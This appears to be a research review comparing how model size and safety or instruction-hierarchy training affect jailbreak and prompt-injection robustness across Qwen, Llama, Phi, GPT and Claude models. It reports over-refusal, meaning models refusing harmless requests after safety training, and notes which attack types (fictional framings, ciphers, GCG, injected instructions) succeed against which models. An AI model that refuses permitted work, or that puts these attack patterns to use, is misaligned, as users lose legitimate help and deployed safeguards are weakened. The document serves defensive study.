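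Confused replies are a likely cause of judge errors, because very small models produce many of them and they are hard to score. Pal tried the harshest assumption, that the judge had wrongly counted every confused reply as a successful attack, and subtracted them all from the successes. The small models other than Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini still had an average attack success rate of about 40%, compared with about 16% for the large ones. Pal concluded that judge errors alone are unlikely to explain the size effect.

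That conclusion holds for the gap between small and large models, but the subtraction almost erases the differences among the small ones. Qwen2.5-0.5B and 7B end up at 39.7% and 38.9%, and the 1B and 3B Llamas at 40.9% and 36.4%, a difference within the margin of error. The models in each pair were run the same way. Only the drop to the 70B class clearly remains, and the hosting changed there. Hosting alone seems unlikely to have taken Qwen's rate from 39% to 11%, and the subtraction is deliberately extreme. Still, every size difference in these two families is either unclear after the subtraction or coincides with a change in hosting.

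### Studies that found no effect, or the reverse

*HarmBench* (2024), which became a standard benchmark for jailbreaks, compared sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters in six model families, using four attack methods. It found no correlation between size and robustness within families but large differences between them. One of the attacks, GCG, uses the model's weights to search for a string of characters that, when added to a request, will make the model comply. GCG succeeded 31.8% of the time against Llama 2 7B and 30.2% against Llama 2 13B. *HarmBench* concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size.

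This result depends partly on how replies are scored. *HarmBench* counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to do the harmful task, even if, say, the spyware it wrote would not run, which separates willingness from ability. The copyright tests were an exception, because the judge checked whether the protected text appeared in the reply. On those, the ASR rose for the largest models, probably because the smaller ones couldn't reproduce the text. A study that counts only competent harmful answers will likewise make small models look safer.

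Pal suggests several reasons for finding a steep trend where *HarmBench* found none. Pal used fixed templates instead of attacks optimised against each model, tested much smaller models, mixed two Llama generations and didn't standardise the sampling. The smaller models can't be the whole explanation, because Pal's steepest drop was between 7B and 72B, within the range *HarmBench* covered.

Being small may help very small models resist some attacks. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 59 models, from 135 million to about 5 billion parameters, with 12 methods, including plain requests. It found no detectable relationship between size and average attack success rate (rank correlation +0.11, p = 0.51). But larger models tended to be easier to break with AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive, two attacks that rely on the meaning of the prompt.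 The correlations for these attacks were +0.44 and +0.50, both statistically significant.

Wang and colleagues think that larger models are better at understanding and following elaborate prompts, including malicious ones. A very small model may misinterpret the prompt and give an irrelevant reply, which counts as a failed attack. In the SmolLM2 family, AutoDAN never succeeded against the 135-million-parameter version, but succeeded 34.3% of the time against the 360-million version and 61.4% against the 1.7-billion version. The smallest model was still not safe, since it complied with 47.1% of harmful requests when asked directly.

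In the StableLM 2 family, the 12-billion-parameter chat model complied with 18.6% of plain harmful requests, compared with 75.7% for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. But AutoDAN attacks succeeded more often against the larger model, at 85.7% compared with 65.7%. Greater size apparently helped the model recognise harmful requests when they were stated openly, but not when they were disguised.

The correlation of +0.11 was calculated across 15 families, so it mixes the effect of size with differences between developers. Comparisons within a family are more relevant here, and some of them contradict Pal's results for the same models. In the table, the first two columns of figures cover fixed, prewritten jailbreak prompts, and the last column averages all 12 methods.

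| Model | Pal: templates | Wang and colleagues: human-written jailbreaks | Wang and colleagues: average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 70.8% | 14.9% | 40.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.2% | 37.7% | 38.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 25.4% | 28.0% | 36.1% |

In Pal's test, Llama-3.2-3B was about 12 points more robust than the 1B model. In the other study, it was about 10 points less robust, both on human-written jailbreaks and on average. The failure rates for Qwen2.5-0.5B differ even more, at 70.8% in Pal's test and 14.9% in the other study. The two studies used different requests, and confused replies may account for some of the gap, but subtracting all of them would still leave Pal's figure at 39.7%. For models this small, the ranking by size seems to depend on the test.

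### How safety training could reconcile the results

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, offer the most promising explanation of why these studies disagree. They started with models that had no safety training, mainly Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They turned each model into a classifier by replacing the part that chooses the next word with one that chooses between two labels, such as spam and not spam. An attack added a short string to the text and succeeded if it changed a correct label to a wrong one. This is less realistic than a jailbreak, but success is unambiguous. Even the smallest models did well on most of the tasks before the attack, so low ability distorts the comparison less.

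Among models without safety training, larger ones resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, GCG succeeded nearly every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task that compared the lengths of two words. Qwen2.5 classifiers gave similarly mixed results.

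The researchers then trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round, they attacked the current model, added the attacked examples with their correct labels to the training set, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the ASR from above 90% to below 20%. The larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each example takes more computation to process in a larger model, so the larger models needed more computation overall.

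If a developer trains every model in a family on the same safety examples, the larger ones should be more robust. Without safety training, there is no reason to expect a steady trend. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reported this pattern in models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Among models trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless, the larger ones were harder to attack. Size made no difference for plain language models, models that were only prompted to behave well, or models that used a filter to pick the best of several replies. Howe and colleagues tested the safety-trained chat versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on forbidden requests and found that robustness rose with every step in size.

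The explanation doesn't account for every result. Llama 2's chat models had safety training, yet GCG worked equally well at 7B and 13B. The larger model is less than twice the size of the smaller one, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed, but *HarmBench* found no trend in families that went up to 70B either. Howe and colleagues also report that adversarial training didn't widen the lead of larger models that were already ahead, so larger models may need fewer examples partly because they start out more resistant. Developers also don't necessarily use the same safety examples at every size. If a developer kept training each model until it passed a fixed test, the family would show no size trend, which would be consistent with the near-perfect scores of Qwen3.5 models from 4 to 122 billion parameters.

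Greater general ability may also make a model easier to jailbreak in some ways and harder in others. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, found that when one language model attacks another, success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. Among tiny models, however, more capable targets seem easier to jailbreak, because a target has to understand an attack for it to work. Together, these effects could make mid-sized models the most vulnerable. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, did find that vulnerability peaked at 14 billion parameters in Qwen2.5, 9 billion in Qwen3.5 and 12 billion in Google's Gemma. This explanation is speculative, since nobody has tested both effects in one experiment.

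The adversarial training results also suggest how a new small model could become as resistant to jailbreaks as an old large one. With enough rounds of training, Howe and colleagues got models of every size below a 5% ASR, and extra examples take little compute to process in a small model. A developer that improves its collection of attacks between generations can therefore make up for a lack of parameters, at least against those attacks.

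Smaller models were worse at applying what they had learned to a changed attack. The researchers trained Pythia models against attack strings at the end of the text, then moved the strings to 90% of the way through. The larger models kept most of their robustness, while the smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the strings came at the start, no model resisted them reliably. GPT-5.6 Luna loosely fits this pattern, since it nearly tied with the flagship Sol on OpenAI's own injection test but did much worse on attacks from outside the company. The comparison is limited because the experiment used classifiers far smaller than any flagship.

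### Newer small models that did worse

Meta released Llama-3.2-3B about two months after Llama-3.1-70B, but the newer model was much easier to jailbreak. In Pal's test, the templates succeeded 53.8% of the time against it and 17.4% of the time against the older model. This isn't surprising, since the older model was only two months older and about 23 times as large, and the flaw in hosting also worked against the smaller model.

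In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) avoided the hosting problem by running seven models locally with the same software and settings. They sent each model 250 prompts, 50 for each of five attack types. Llama-3.2-3B had an ASR of 30.8%, compared with 18.4% for the older Llama-3.1-8B and 17.2% for the older Llama-3-8B. The gap is too large to be sampling noise, although the 8B models are less than three times the size of the 3B model.

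Nearly all of the gap between the 3B model and the two 8B models comes from one type of attack, in which the prompt presents the request as hypothetical or as part of a creative writing project. These attacks succeeded 82% of the time against the 3B model, compared with 26% against Llama-3.1-8B and 18% against Llama-3-8B. Requests disguised with ciphers or odd spellings worked about equally well on all three, at 60% to 64%. The smaller model's weakness seems fairly specific, so a study with a different mix of attacks could easily have missed it.

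The gap also depends on counting partly harmful replies, which give some harmful content but with heavy caveats or missing details. If only clearly harmful replies count, the rates are 1.2% for the 3B model (3 of 250 replies), 0.4% for Llama-3.1-8B (1 of 250) and 1.6% for Llama-3-8B (4 of 250), which is no evidence of a difference. Niloy and Rahaman haven't yet validated their judge against human labels, and a first check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. The newer small model seems to engage more readily with fictional framings, but these results don't show that it gives more usable help.

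Their first judge had wrongly made Llama-3.1-8B look much less safe than Llama-3-8B, with attack success rates of 40.8% and 16.8%. It searched for stock refusal phrases, but its list used only straight apostrophes, and Llama-3.1-8B often wrote curly ones. It therefore counted at least 49 of that model's refusals as successful attacks, which accounts for about 20 of the 24 points between the two models. With the better judge, their rates were practically equal.

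Niloy and Rahaman also report that size doesn't significantly predict robustness across their seven models (the rank correlation between size and ASR is −0.64, p = 0.12). This is weak evidence against a size effect, because the correlation is quite strong and in the expected direction, but seven models are too few to establish it.

A comparison by Panfilov and colleagues supports the idea that Meta's later models lost some robustness. The three Llama 2 models and Llama-3-8B were much harder to jailbreak than their general ability would predict, and later Llama releases were not. The researchers attribute the early models' strength to heavy safety tuning. If so, a newer generation can be less robust than an older one, and a newer small model is then at a disadvantage because of its training as well as its size.

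Some newer generations of Alibaba's small models have also been less resistant to jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues tested five generations of Qwen at 1.5 to 1.8 billion parameters, so size hardly varied. The average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 33.5% for the original Qwen to 60.1% for Qwen1.5, fell to 38.4% for Qwen2, then rose to 40.3% for Qwen2.5 and 50.4% for Qwen3, about 17 points above the original. Qwen3 may have been better at following complicated prompts, which would make some attacks more effective, but its ASR on plain harmful requests was higher too, at 24.3% compared with 14.3% for the original Qwen.

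### Phi-3.5-mini

Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, is the best candidate for a small model that resists jailbreaks better than its size would suggest. Its ASR under Pal's templates was 25.4%, less than half that of Llama-3.2-3B or Gemma-2-2B and 26 points below that of Qwen2.5-7B, which has nearly twice as many parameters. However, its ASR was 8 points higher than Llama-3.1-70B's.

Phi-3.5-mini's lead over similar-sized models appears to survive the subtraction of confused replies. By Pal's own figures, the subtraction lowers Phi-3.5-mini to 16.2% and Llama-3.2-3B to 36.4%, a gap of 20 points. It also makes Phi-3.5-mini about as robust as Llama-3.1-70B, at 15.3%. Pal nonetheless says that the lead does not survive the subtraction, and calls it the least stable result in the study.

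The difference in sampling settings is a better reason for doubt. Phi-3.5-mini always chose the most likely next word, while the Llama and Qwen models that ran locally chose at random among likely words. This difference can change how often a model complies, and Pal didn't rerun the models with the same setting.

Other studies also give mixed support. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Phi-3.5-mini's average ASR was 36.1%, only about three points below Llama-3.2-3B's, and on human-written jailbreaks it did 11 points worse than Llama. Yi and colleagues found that Phi-3.5-mini resisted two attacks much better than Qwen2.5-3B. GCG succeeded 20% of the time against Phi-3.5-mini and 80% against Qwen, and an attack that hides the request in nested fictional scenes succeeded 30% of the time against Phi-3.5-mini and 76% against Qwen. But the Phi models did badly when the attackers translated requests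 into other languages. Phi-3.5-mini may well be more robust than similar-sized models against some attacks, but there is no good evidence that it is more robust in general.

The models' internal activity may offer a reason. Pal recorded this activity in Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen2.5-0.5B on 120 pairs of refusals and compliant replies, and measured the distance between the two kinds of reply in standard deviations. For plain requests, the distance was 6.78 in Phi-3.5-mini and 1.58 in Qwen. With the jailbreak templates, it fell to 3.97 in Phi-3.5-mini and to 0.36 in Qwen, where the two kinds of reply were almost indistinguishable. This could be an effect of size, since the Phi model is nearly eight times larger. A comparison with Llama-3.2-3B, which is closer in size to Phi-3.5-mini, would be more informative.

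Training data could also explain Phi's results. Wang and colleagues point out that the Phi-3 mini models were safer on average and more capable than Llama-3.2-3B, although Microsoft trained them on 3.3 trillion tokens of carefully selected, textbook-like text and Llama was trained on 9 trillion tokens. They present this explanation only as a hypothesis, because the models also differ in architecture and safety training.

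## Experiments that change training and keep size fixed

Two commercial models from different generations differ in many ways. A researcher can avoid this by giving one model extra safety training and comparing it with the original. The parameter count stays the same, so it can't explain any change in robustness.

### Teaching GPT-3.5 Turbo a hierarchy

In 2024, OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, to prioritize higher-ranked instructions, such as a developer's, over lower-ranked ones, such as a user's. The training examples taught it to follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it was compatible with the higher-ranked ones. If a developer sets up a car salesman bot and a user asks it to speak Spanish, the request is "aligned" and the model should follow it. An order to sell a car for $1 is "misaligned", and the model should ignore it or, if it can't otherwise proceed, refuse.

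To make aligned examples, OpenAI had a language model write compound requests, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish," and split each into parts: "write a poem," "use Spanish," "use 20 lines." OpenAI then placed the parts at different ranks and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if the whole request had come from the system message. This taught the model to follow a low-ranked instruction unless a higher-ranked one forbids it.

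For misaligned examples, the target was the answer the model would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. For tasks such as translation, OpenAI produced these answers by context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if it had been given a prompt that is no longer there. OpenAI added a system message telling a model to treat any instructions in the text as part of the data. It used GPT-4 to find replies in which the model had followed the planted instruction anyway, and discarded them. Then it removed the added message and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the remaining replies. After training, when a text to be translated contained an order to output a certain command, the model translated the order into Spanish instead of obeying it.

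Training on instruction-hierarchy examples improved defence against system-prompt extraction by 63%. It also improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 30%, although OpenAI had deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data. The comparison model was GPT-3.5 Turbo with similar fine-tuning but no hierarchy examples, so extra training in general can't explain the difference. Describing the hierarchy in a system message, without any training, worked much less well.

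The jailbreak result is odd because OpenAI put the jailbreaks in the system message, at the top of the hierarchy, so a model that only applied the ranking would have obeyed them. The gain presumably came from something broader, such as a tendency to resist text meant to cancel rules. That would also fit the rise in over-refusal on two tests, one made up of harmless questions about the system message and the other of harmless requests wrapped in jailbreaks. The model had probably learned, in part, to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak.

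### How IH-Challenge works

In March 2026, Guo and colleagues at OpenAI published a larger experiment. They used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5 mini further on a dataset called IH-Challenge, and named the result GPT-5-Mini-R. In reinforcement learning, a model generates replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

OpenAI describes three ways this training can go wrong. The model may fail because the instructions are too complicated, so it learns nothing about which ones take priority. A language model acting as judge may give the wrong score. The model may also learn a shortcut, such as refusing everything. The tasks in IH-Challenge are therefore very simple, varied, and scored by short Python programs.

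Each task has a high-ranked rule, an empty slot where an attacker writes a lower-ranked message, and a program that checks whether the reply obeys the rule. The rule might be to include the word "kiwi", to answer in valid JSON (a data format), or to keep a PIN secret. The attacker's message doesn't affect how the program judges a reply. Language models are less dependable judges. Guo and colleagues describe a case in which the system message required lower-case labels such as "positive", and a developer message asked for a capital letter. The model correctly answered "positive", but the judge ruled that the attack had succeeded.

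The hierarchy's rule for conflicts has a compact form in symbols. Let B₀ be all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of the i-th party, counting down from the top. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

In one of OpenAI's examples, the system message bans the word "pixel" and the user asks for a definition of it. B₁ is the set of all replies that avoid the word, and C₂ is the set of all replies that define it. Some replies do both, such as one that describes the smallest unit of a digital image, so B₂ is the set of definitions that avoid the word. Suppose the model also reads a web page containing an instruction to begin its answer with "pixel". No reply in B₂ does that, so B₃ is the same as B₂, and the model should ignore the page and still answer the user.

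A program that checks only for the banned word would pass a flat refusal, even though the rule calls for a definition. Guo and colleagues guard against this with a separate group of tasks. In one, the system message tells the model to keep the PIN 4667 secret, and the user asks for a dummy PIN for testing. An attacker model rewrites this harmless request to sound forbidden, and a refusal counts as a failure.

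The attacker, a language model with no safety guardrails and fixed weights, also fills the slots in the other tasks. It writes a message, tests whether the message makes the current version of GPT-5 mini break the rule, and revises the message until the attacker stops or runs out of attempts. GPT-5 mini then gives several replies to the final message, the program scores them, and the training adjusts GPT-5 mini's weights. The attacks get harder over time because the attacker is working against a model that keeps improving.

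### What changed in GPT-5-Mini-R

The table gives percentages. Higher is better in every row except the one for unsafe behaviour.

| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, average of 16 benchmarks | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| Robustness to adaptive human attackers | 63.8 | 88.2 |
| Unsafe behaviour, with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44 | 100 |
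| CyberSecEval 2, a public test | 88 | 91 |
| Conflicts between user and system | 84 | 95 |
| Conflicts between developer and system | 86 | 86 |
| Chat win rate against o1 | 71 | 66 |
| User preference score | 46 | 40 |

The ten-point average gain includes tests that use the same kinds of task as the training. On the 12 tests from other sources, the average rose from 88.9% to 94.8%, a gain of 5.9 points. Injection scores also rose more on OpenAI's own fixed set of attacks (56 points) than on the public test (3 points), although the public test left much less room for improvement.

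The human test is more convincing because the attackers could adapt. Guo and colleagues hired 127 people and offered a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type, split among those who succeeded. The attackers succeeded on 11.7% of tasks against GPT-5-Mini-R and 36.2% against the original, even though they made more attempts per task against GPT-5-Mini-R (an average of 52, compared with 33). The margin of error on the difference in success rates is about seven percentage points. The tasks were of the same kind as those used in training, such as extracting a PIN, so the result is strong evidence about protecting rules but weaker evidence about resisting jailbreaks for harmful content.

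The best evidence on harmful content is the fall in unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%. OpenAI measured this on difficult conversations of the kind ChatGPT receives, with a written safety policy in the system prompt. IH-Challenge contains no such conversations, because a short program can't grade them. Training on tasks with PINs and banned words apparently made the model better at applying a safety policy. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 also benefited far more than Haiku 3.5 from written safety instructions, and a similar change in training may have contributed to that difference.

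The guard against over-refusal mattered a great deal. Guo and colleagues repeated the training without those tasks:

| Training tasks | Robustness | Avoiding over-refusal | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 77.3 |
| Without the over-refusal tasks | 95.7 | 83.1 | 97.4 | 61.3 |

A developer who looked only at robustness and safety would choose the second version, which is 16 points less helpful.

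Even with the full version, the model's win rate in chat against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI's announcement lists both drops under the heading "No capability regressions". That heading is accurate for the science and mathematics tests, where scores barely moved, but the drops in chat win rate and user preference would matter to a company selling a chatbot.

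Scores on conflicts between developer and system messages did not improve, and Guo and colleagues don't explain why. The grader may be part of the reason. Many of the tests from outside IH-Challenge use a language model as judge, and both of the judge errors that Guo and colleagues publish involve a developer message that contradicts the system message. A judge that wrongly fails good replies would limit the score. This gap matters less for jailbreak resistance because jailbreaks usually come from users.

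GPT-5-Mini-R is also vulnerable to a stronger attacker. Guo and colleagues froze its weights and used reinforcement learning to train a version of GPT-5 without safety guardrails to beat it. The attacker's success rate started low but kept climbing. They don't report the same test against the original GPT-5 mini, so it is unclear how much harder the new training makes this attack.

### One recipe at several sizes

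OpenAI's two experiments each used a single model, so they can't show whether the same training would help a larger model more. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) partly answers this question by applying one recipe to Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Like IH-Challenge, the recipe uses simple tasks graded by programs, but the conflicting messages are fixed in advance. None of its roughly 7,200 tasks concerns safety. In one, the system message asks for at least eight highlighted sections and the user asks for no special formatting. The models learn to reason about which instruction prevails before they answer.

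The table gives the percentage of harmful jailbreak prompts that each model resisted on WildJailbreak, a public benchmark. The models had the same safety rules in the system prompt before and after training.

| Model | Before training | After training | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.8 | 45.4 | 18.6 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.0 | 58.8 | 22.8 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.4 | 68.2 | 17.8 | 0.75 |

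These results fill in the two-by-two grid, with only the training recipe changing between columns. The 8B model with the new training beat the 14B model without it by 8.4 points, because the training added 22.8 points and the size gap without it was 14.4. The 4B model with the new training lost to the same 14B model by 5.0 points, because the training added only 18.6 points and the size gap was 23.6. The same recipe can therefore make up for a moderate difference in size but not a large one.

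The larger models showed no sign of gaining more from training. Zheng and colleagues report a 27.6-point gain for the 14B model, but they measure it against a weaker baseline, whose prompt didn't tell the model to reason about the hierarchy. With matching prompts, the gain is 17.8 points. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer mixture-of-experts model, gained 14.2 points, or 0.67 in log-odds. These results cover a narrow range of sizes and only fixed jailbreak prompts. They are compatible with Howe and colleagues' finding that larger classifiers need fewer examples, since both studies suggest that training helps at every size without widening the larger models' lead.

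Two control runs on the 8B model help identify what produced the gain. With random rewards, the model got no better at resolving conflicts, and attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game about getting past a system prompt, succeeded more often than before. Training only on instructions that didn't conflict lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 64.1% to 58.0%, while the full recipe lowered it to 41.3%. Practice following instructions therefore accounts for about a quarter of the gain, and practice resolving conflicts seems to account for most of the rest. Over-refusal is unlikely to explain much of the gain, since the 8B model still answered 97.6% of harmless prompts, down from 99.2%.

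Such small training sets may work because the models already have much of the necessary ability. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) told Google's Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English and later asked it for a reply in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time when one unrelated exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. Yet it was almost always right when asked directly whether the instructions conflicted. Training may therefore largely teach models to act on conflicts they can already recognise.

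Zheng and colleagues found that training Qwen3-8B only on single-turn examples raised its score on conflicts in multi-turn conversations from 40.6% to 84.5%. This counts against the concern, raised by the previous result, that the benefits of training on short conversations might fade in long ones.

### The Egida study

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, trained directly on jailbreaks. They used two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. For one example, the quantity that training minimises is

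−log σ(β · Δr)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Δr measures how much more the model has shifted towards the preferred answer than towards the rejected one since training began. It is the change in the log-probability of the preferred answer minus the change for the rejected answer.

The Egida dataset combines 2,949 harmful requests with 20 styles of jailbreak. In training, the rejected answers were unsafe replies from the model being trained, and the preferred answers were safe replies from two unrelated models. The test used only topics and jailbreak styles absent from training, so a model could not do well just by memorizing the attacks.

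Training lowered attack success rates by 10 to 30 percentage points, at a computing cost of about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one. HPAI-BSC's *Qwen2.5 72B Instruct Egida DPO*, the researchers' page for one of the trained models, reports that the rate for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 23.5% to 12.5% on the Egida test. Its refusals of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts rose from 10.2% to 17.0%, so some of the improvement probably came from the model becoming more cautious in general.

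Before this training, the larger models were significantly safer. After training on 1,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than Qwen2.5-72B, which is nine times its size. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues don't make clear whether they mean the original Qwen model or Qwen after training on the same number of examples. If they mean the original, the result resembles the commercial comparisons, with a newly trained small model beating a large one without the extra training. If they mean the trained version, the result shows that the developer's earlier choices can outweigh both size and the extra training. Either way, the models come from different companies, so they differ in more than size and extra training.

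Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues concluded that how well the training worked depended more on a model's family than on its size, but they could not determine why. Meta and Alibaba had pretrained their models on similar amounts of text, and both had already used DPO. The companies' technical reports described no difference that would explain the result.

The models also trained on different examples, because each learned from its own unsafe replies. The small models used batches of 8, while the large ones used batches of 64 and a learning rate ten times higher. One pass through 1,000 examples therefore meant 125 small adjustments for Llama-3.1-8B and about 16 larger ones for Qwen2.5-72B. These settings can't fully explain why some models improved faster than others, because Qwen2.5-7B had the same settings as Llama-3.1-8B and still improved more slowly.

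The Llama models may shift towards refusal more easily. With nearly 4,000 examples, Llama-3.1-70B refused over 20% of the harmless prompts. With 50,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% of a broad set of harmless prompts and 70% of a harder set, while Qwen2.5-72B hardly changed. But Llama-3.1-8B's refusals were fairly stable at 1,000 examples, so over-refusal doesn't explain its early lead.

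The judge, Meta's Llama Guard, is another possible source of bias. It labelled the answers for both training and testing, and agreed with human reviewers 77.7% of the time, about as often as the reviewers agreed with each other. That is good enough to detect a drop of 10 points or more, but the researchers don't report whether it was equally accurate on Llama and Qwen replies.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing ordinary examples into safety training, because every mixture they tried raised the attack success rate. IH-Challenge's over-refusal tasks also made the model slightly less robust, but they preserved much of its usefulness, so the advice holds only for developers who care solely about attack success.

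Changing the training objective can also reduce over-refusal. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on a hierarchy with five ranks, numbered from 0 for the platform's rules to 4 for tool output. They subtracted a margin from β · Δr, so that the model had to prefer the right answer more strongly when the violation was more serious. If rank j tries to override rank i, the margin is

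0.3 × (j − i) × (4 − i)

The value is 4.8 when an instruction in tool output would override the platform's rules, but only 0.3 when it would override the user. The model followed the hierarchy more often than it did with standard DPO, and it refused half as many harmless requests. Since the model and the examples were the same, the gain came from the objective alone.

### What this implies for commercial releases

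These experiments show that changing the safety recipe can affect robustness as much as moving between commercial generations. For example, GPT-5-Mini-R gained 56 points on OpenAI's internal injection test, while GPT-5.6 Luna leads GPT-5.4 by 20 points on a different test. But the experiments don't show that a recipe caused any particular commercial gain. OpenAI used hierarchy training in GPT-4o mini but published no results for a version without it. It describes GPT-5-Mini-R as an internal model, and the drop in chat quality might have kept the same recipe out of a product. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra with an automated attacker and other new techniques, but hasn't reported the effect of each.

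Results for released models also suggest that size still limits what a new generation can achieve. In one test in *IH-Benchmark*, GPT-5 mini scored between 77.6% and 89.5% on three measures of following the hierarchy, well above GPT-4o's 59.2% to 66.3%. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model of the same generation, scored only 42.1% to 52.7%. If OpenAI trained mini and nano in much the same way, the new training was enough for mini to beat the older flagship, but not enough for nano to do so. In another test, GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o were practically level on two of the three measures, so mini's lead depends on the kind of conflict.

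To measure how much of a commercial model's gain in jailbreak resistance comes from the safety recipe, a developer would have to train the new small model twice, once with the new recipe and once with the old one, with everything else the same. Doing this for the large model too would show whether the new recipe helps the large model more.

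## Explanations other than better safety training

Until a developer publishes paired training runs that isolate the effect of the safety recipe, other explanations for a newer small model's low attack success rate can't be ruled out. The model may be too weak to do what the attacker wants. It may reason before it answers, which most older models didn't, or it may have been trained on a larger model's refusals. The attacks may be old ones that appeared in its training data, or the judge may misclassify its replies.

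### Lack of ability

A jailbroken model can try to help and still fail, so a weak model looks more robust than it is if a tester counts only useful answers as successful jailbreaks.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a jailbreak reduces a model's abilities. The Anthropic team gave five Claude models multiple-choice questions from five biology tests, first plainly and then inside each of 28 jailbreaks. Because the questions were harmless, the models had little reason to refuse, so a drop in accuracy mostly reflected confusion. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who attack deployed safeguards, either for Anthropic's bounties or for testing organisations, and 19 of the 28 used ciphers. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

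Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Ciphers caused much of the difference, because Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not. Across all models, the loss was larger on the test that needed the most reasoning (21.8%) than on the one that relied most on recall (12.0%).

Sonnet 4, one of the larger models, is older than Haiku 4.5. Jailbreaks without ciphers reduce Sonnet 4's accuracy much less than Haiku 4.5's, so a test of useful answers would favour the newer small model in this pair.

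Two models with the same ASR can therefore do unequal harm. If the ASR counts every attempt to help, the share of attacks that give the attacker a correct answer is

ASR × accuracy under the jailbreak

Suppose a small and a large model each comply with 10% of attacks, and normally answer 60% and 90% of such questions correctly. After relative losses of 33.1% and 7.7%, their accuracy is about 40% and 83%, so about 4% of attacks on the small model and 8% on the large one produce correct answers. A tester who counted only correct answers would report these figures as the ASRs and might credit the small model with better safety training, although both models complied equally often.

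The real gap could be wider than the one measured on the biology tests, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, while guessing is little use for an open-ended harmful request. On the other hand, Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models. A model that refused because the jailbreak looked suspicious would presumably also lose marks, so the scores would overstate the loss of ability.

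*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in tests of 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models. An attack counted as successful only if the reply fully answered the original question. Some smaller models had lower attack success rates than larger ones because they lost track of complicated instructions and gave incoherent or irrelevant replies.

Lack of ability is a good explanation for the low attack success rates of very small models, but a poor one for some commercial results. For example, o3-mini refused more of the red teamers' prompts than GPT-4o did, so it wasn't just failing to produce the answer. A newer small model may also be more capable than an older large one, and a test that scores how useful the answers are would then make the newer model look less resistant to jailbreaks.

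### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning gives a model time to decode a disguised request and compare it with the rules. In an example from OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), a user encodes a request for untraceable payment methods in a letter-substitution cipher and tells o1 not to print the decoded text. The model decodes it in its chain of thought, notices the trick and refuses.

OpenAI trained o1 to use safety rules in its reasoning. It started with a reasoning model that had no safety training, put the relevant rules in the system prompt, and collected answers whose reasoning cited them. It then removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model on those answers, so that the model learned to recall the rules by itself. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to reward answers that a grader with access to the rules approved of.

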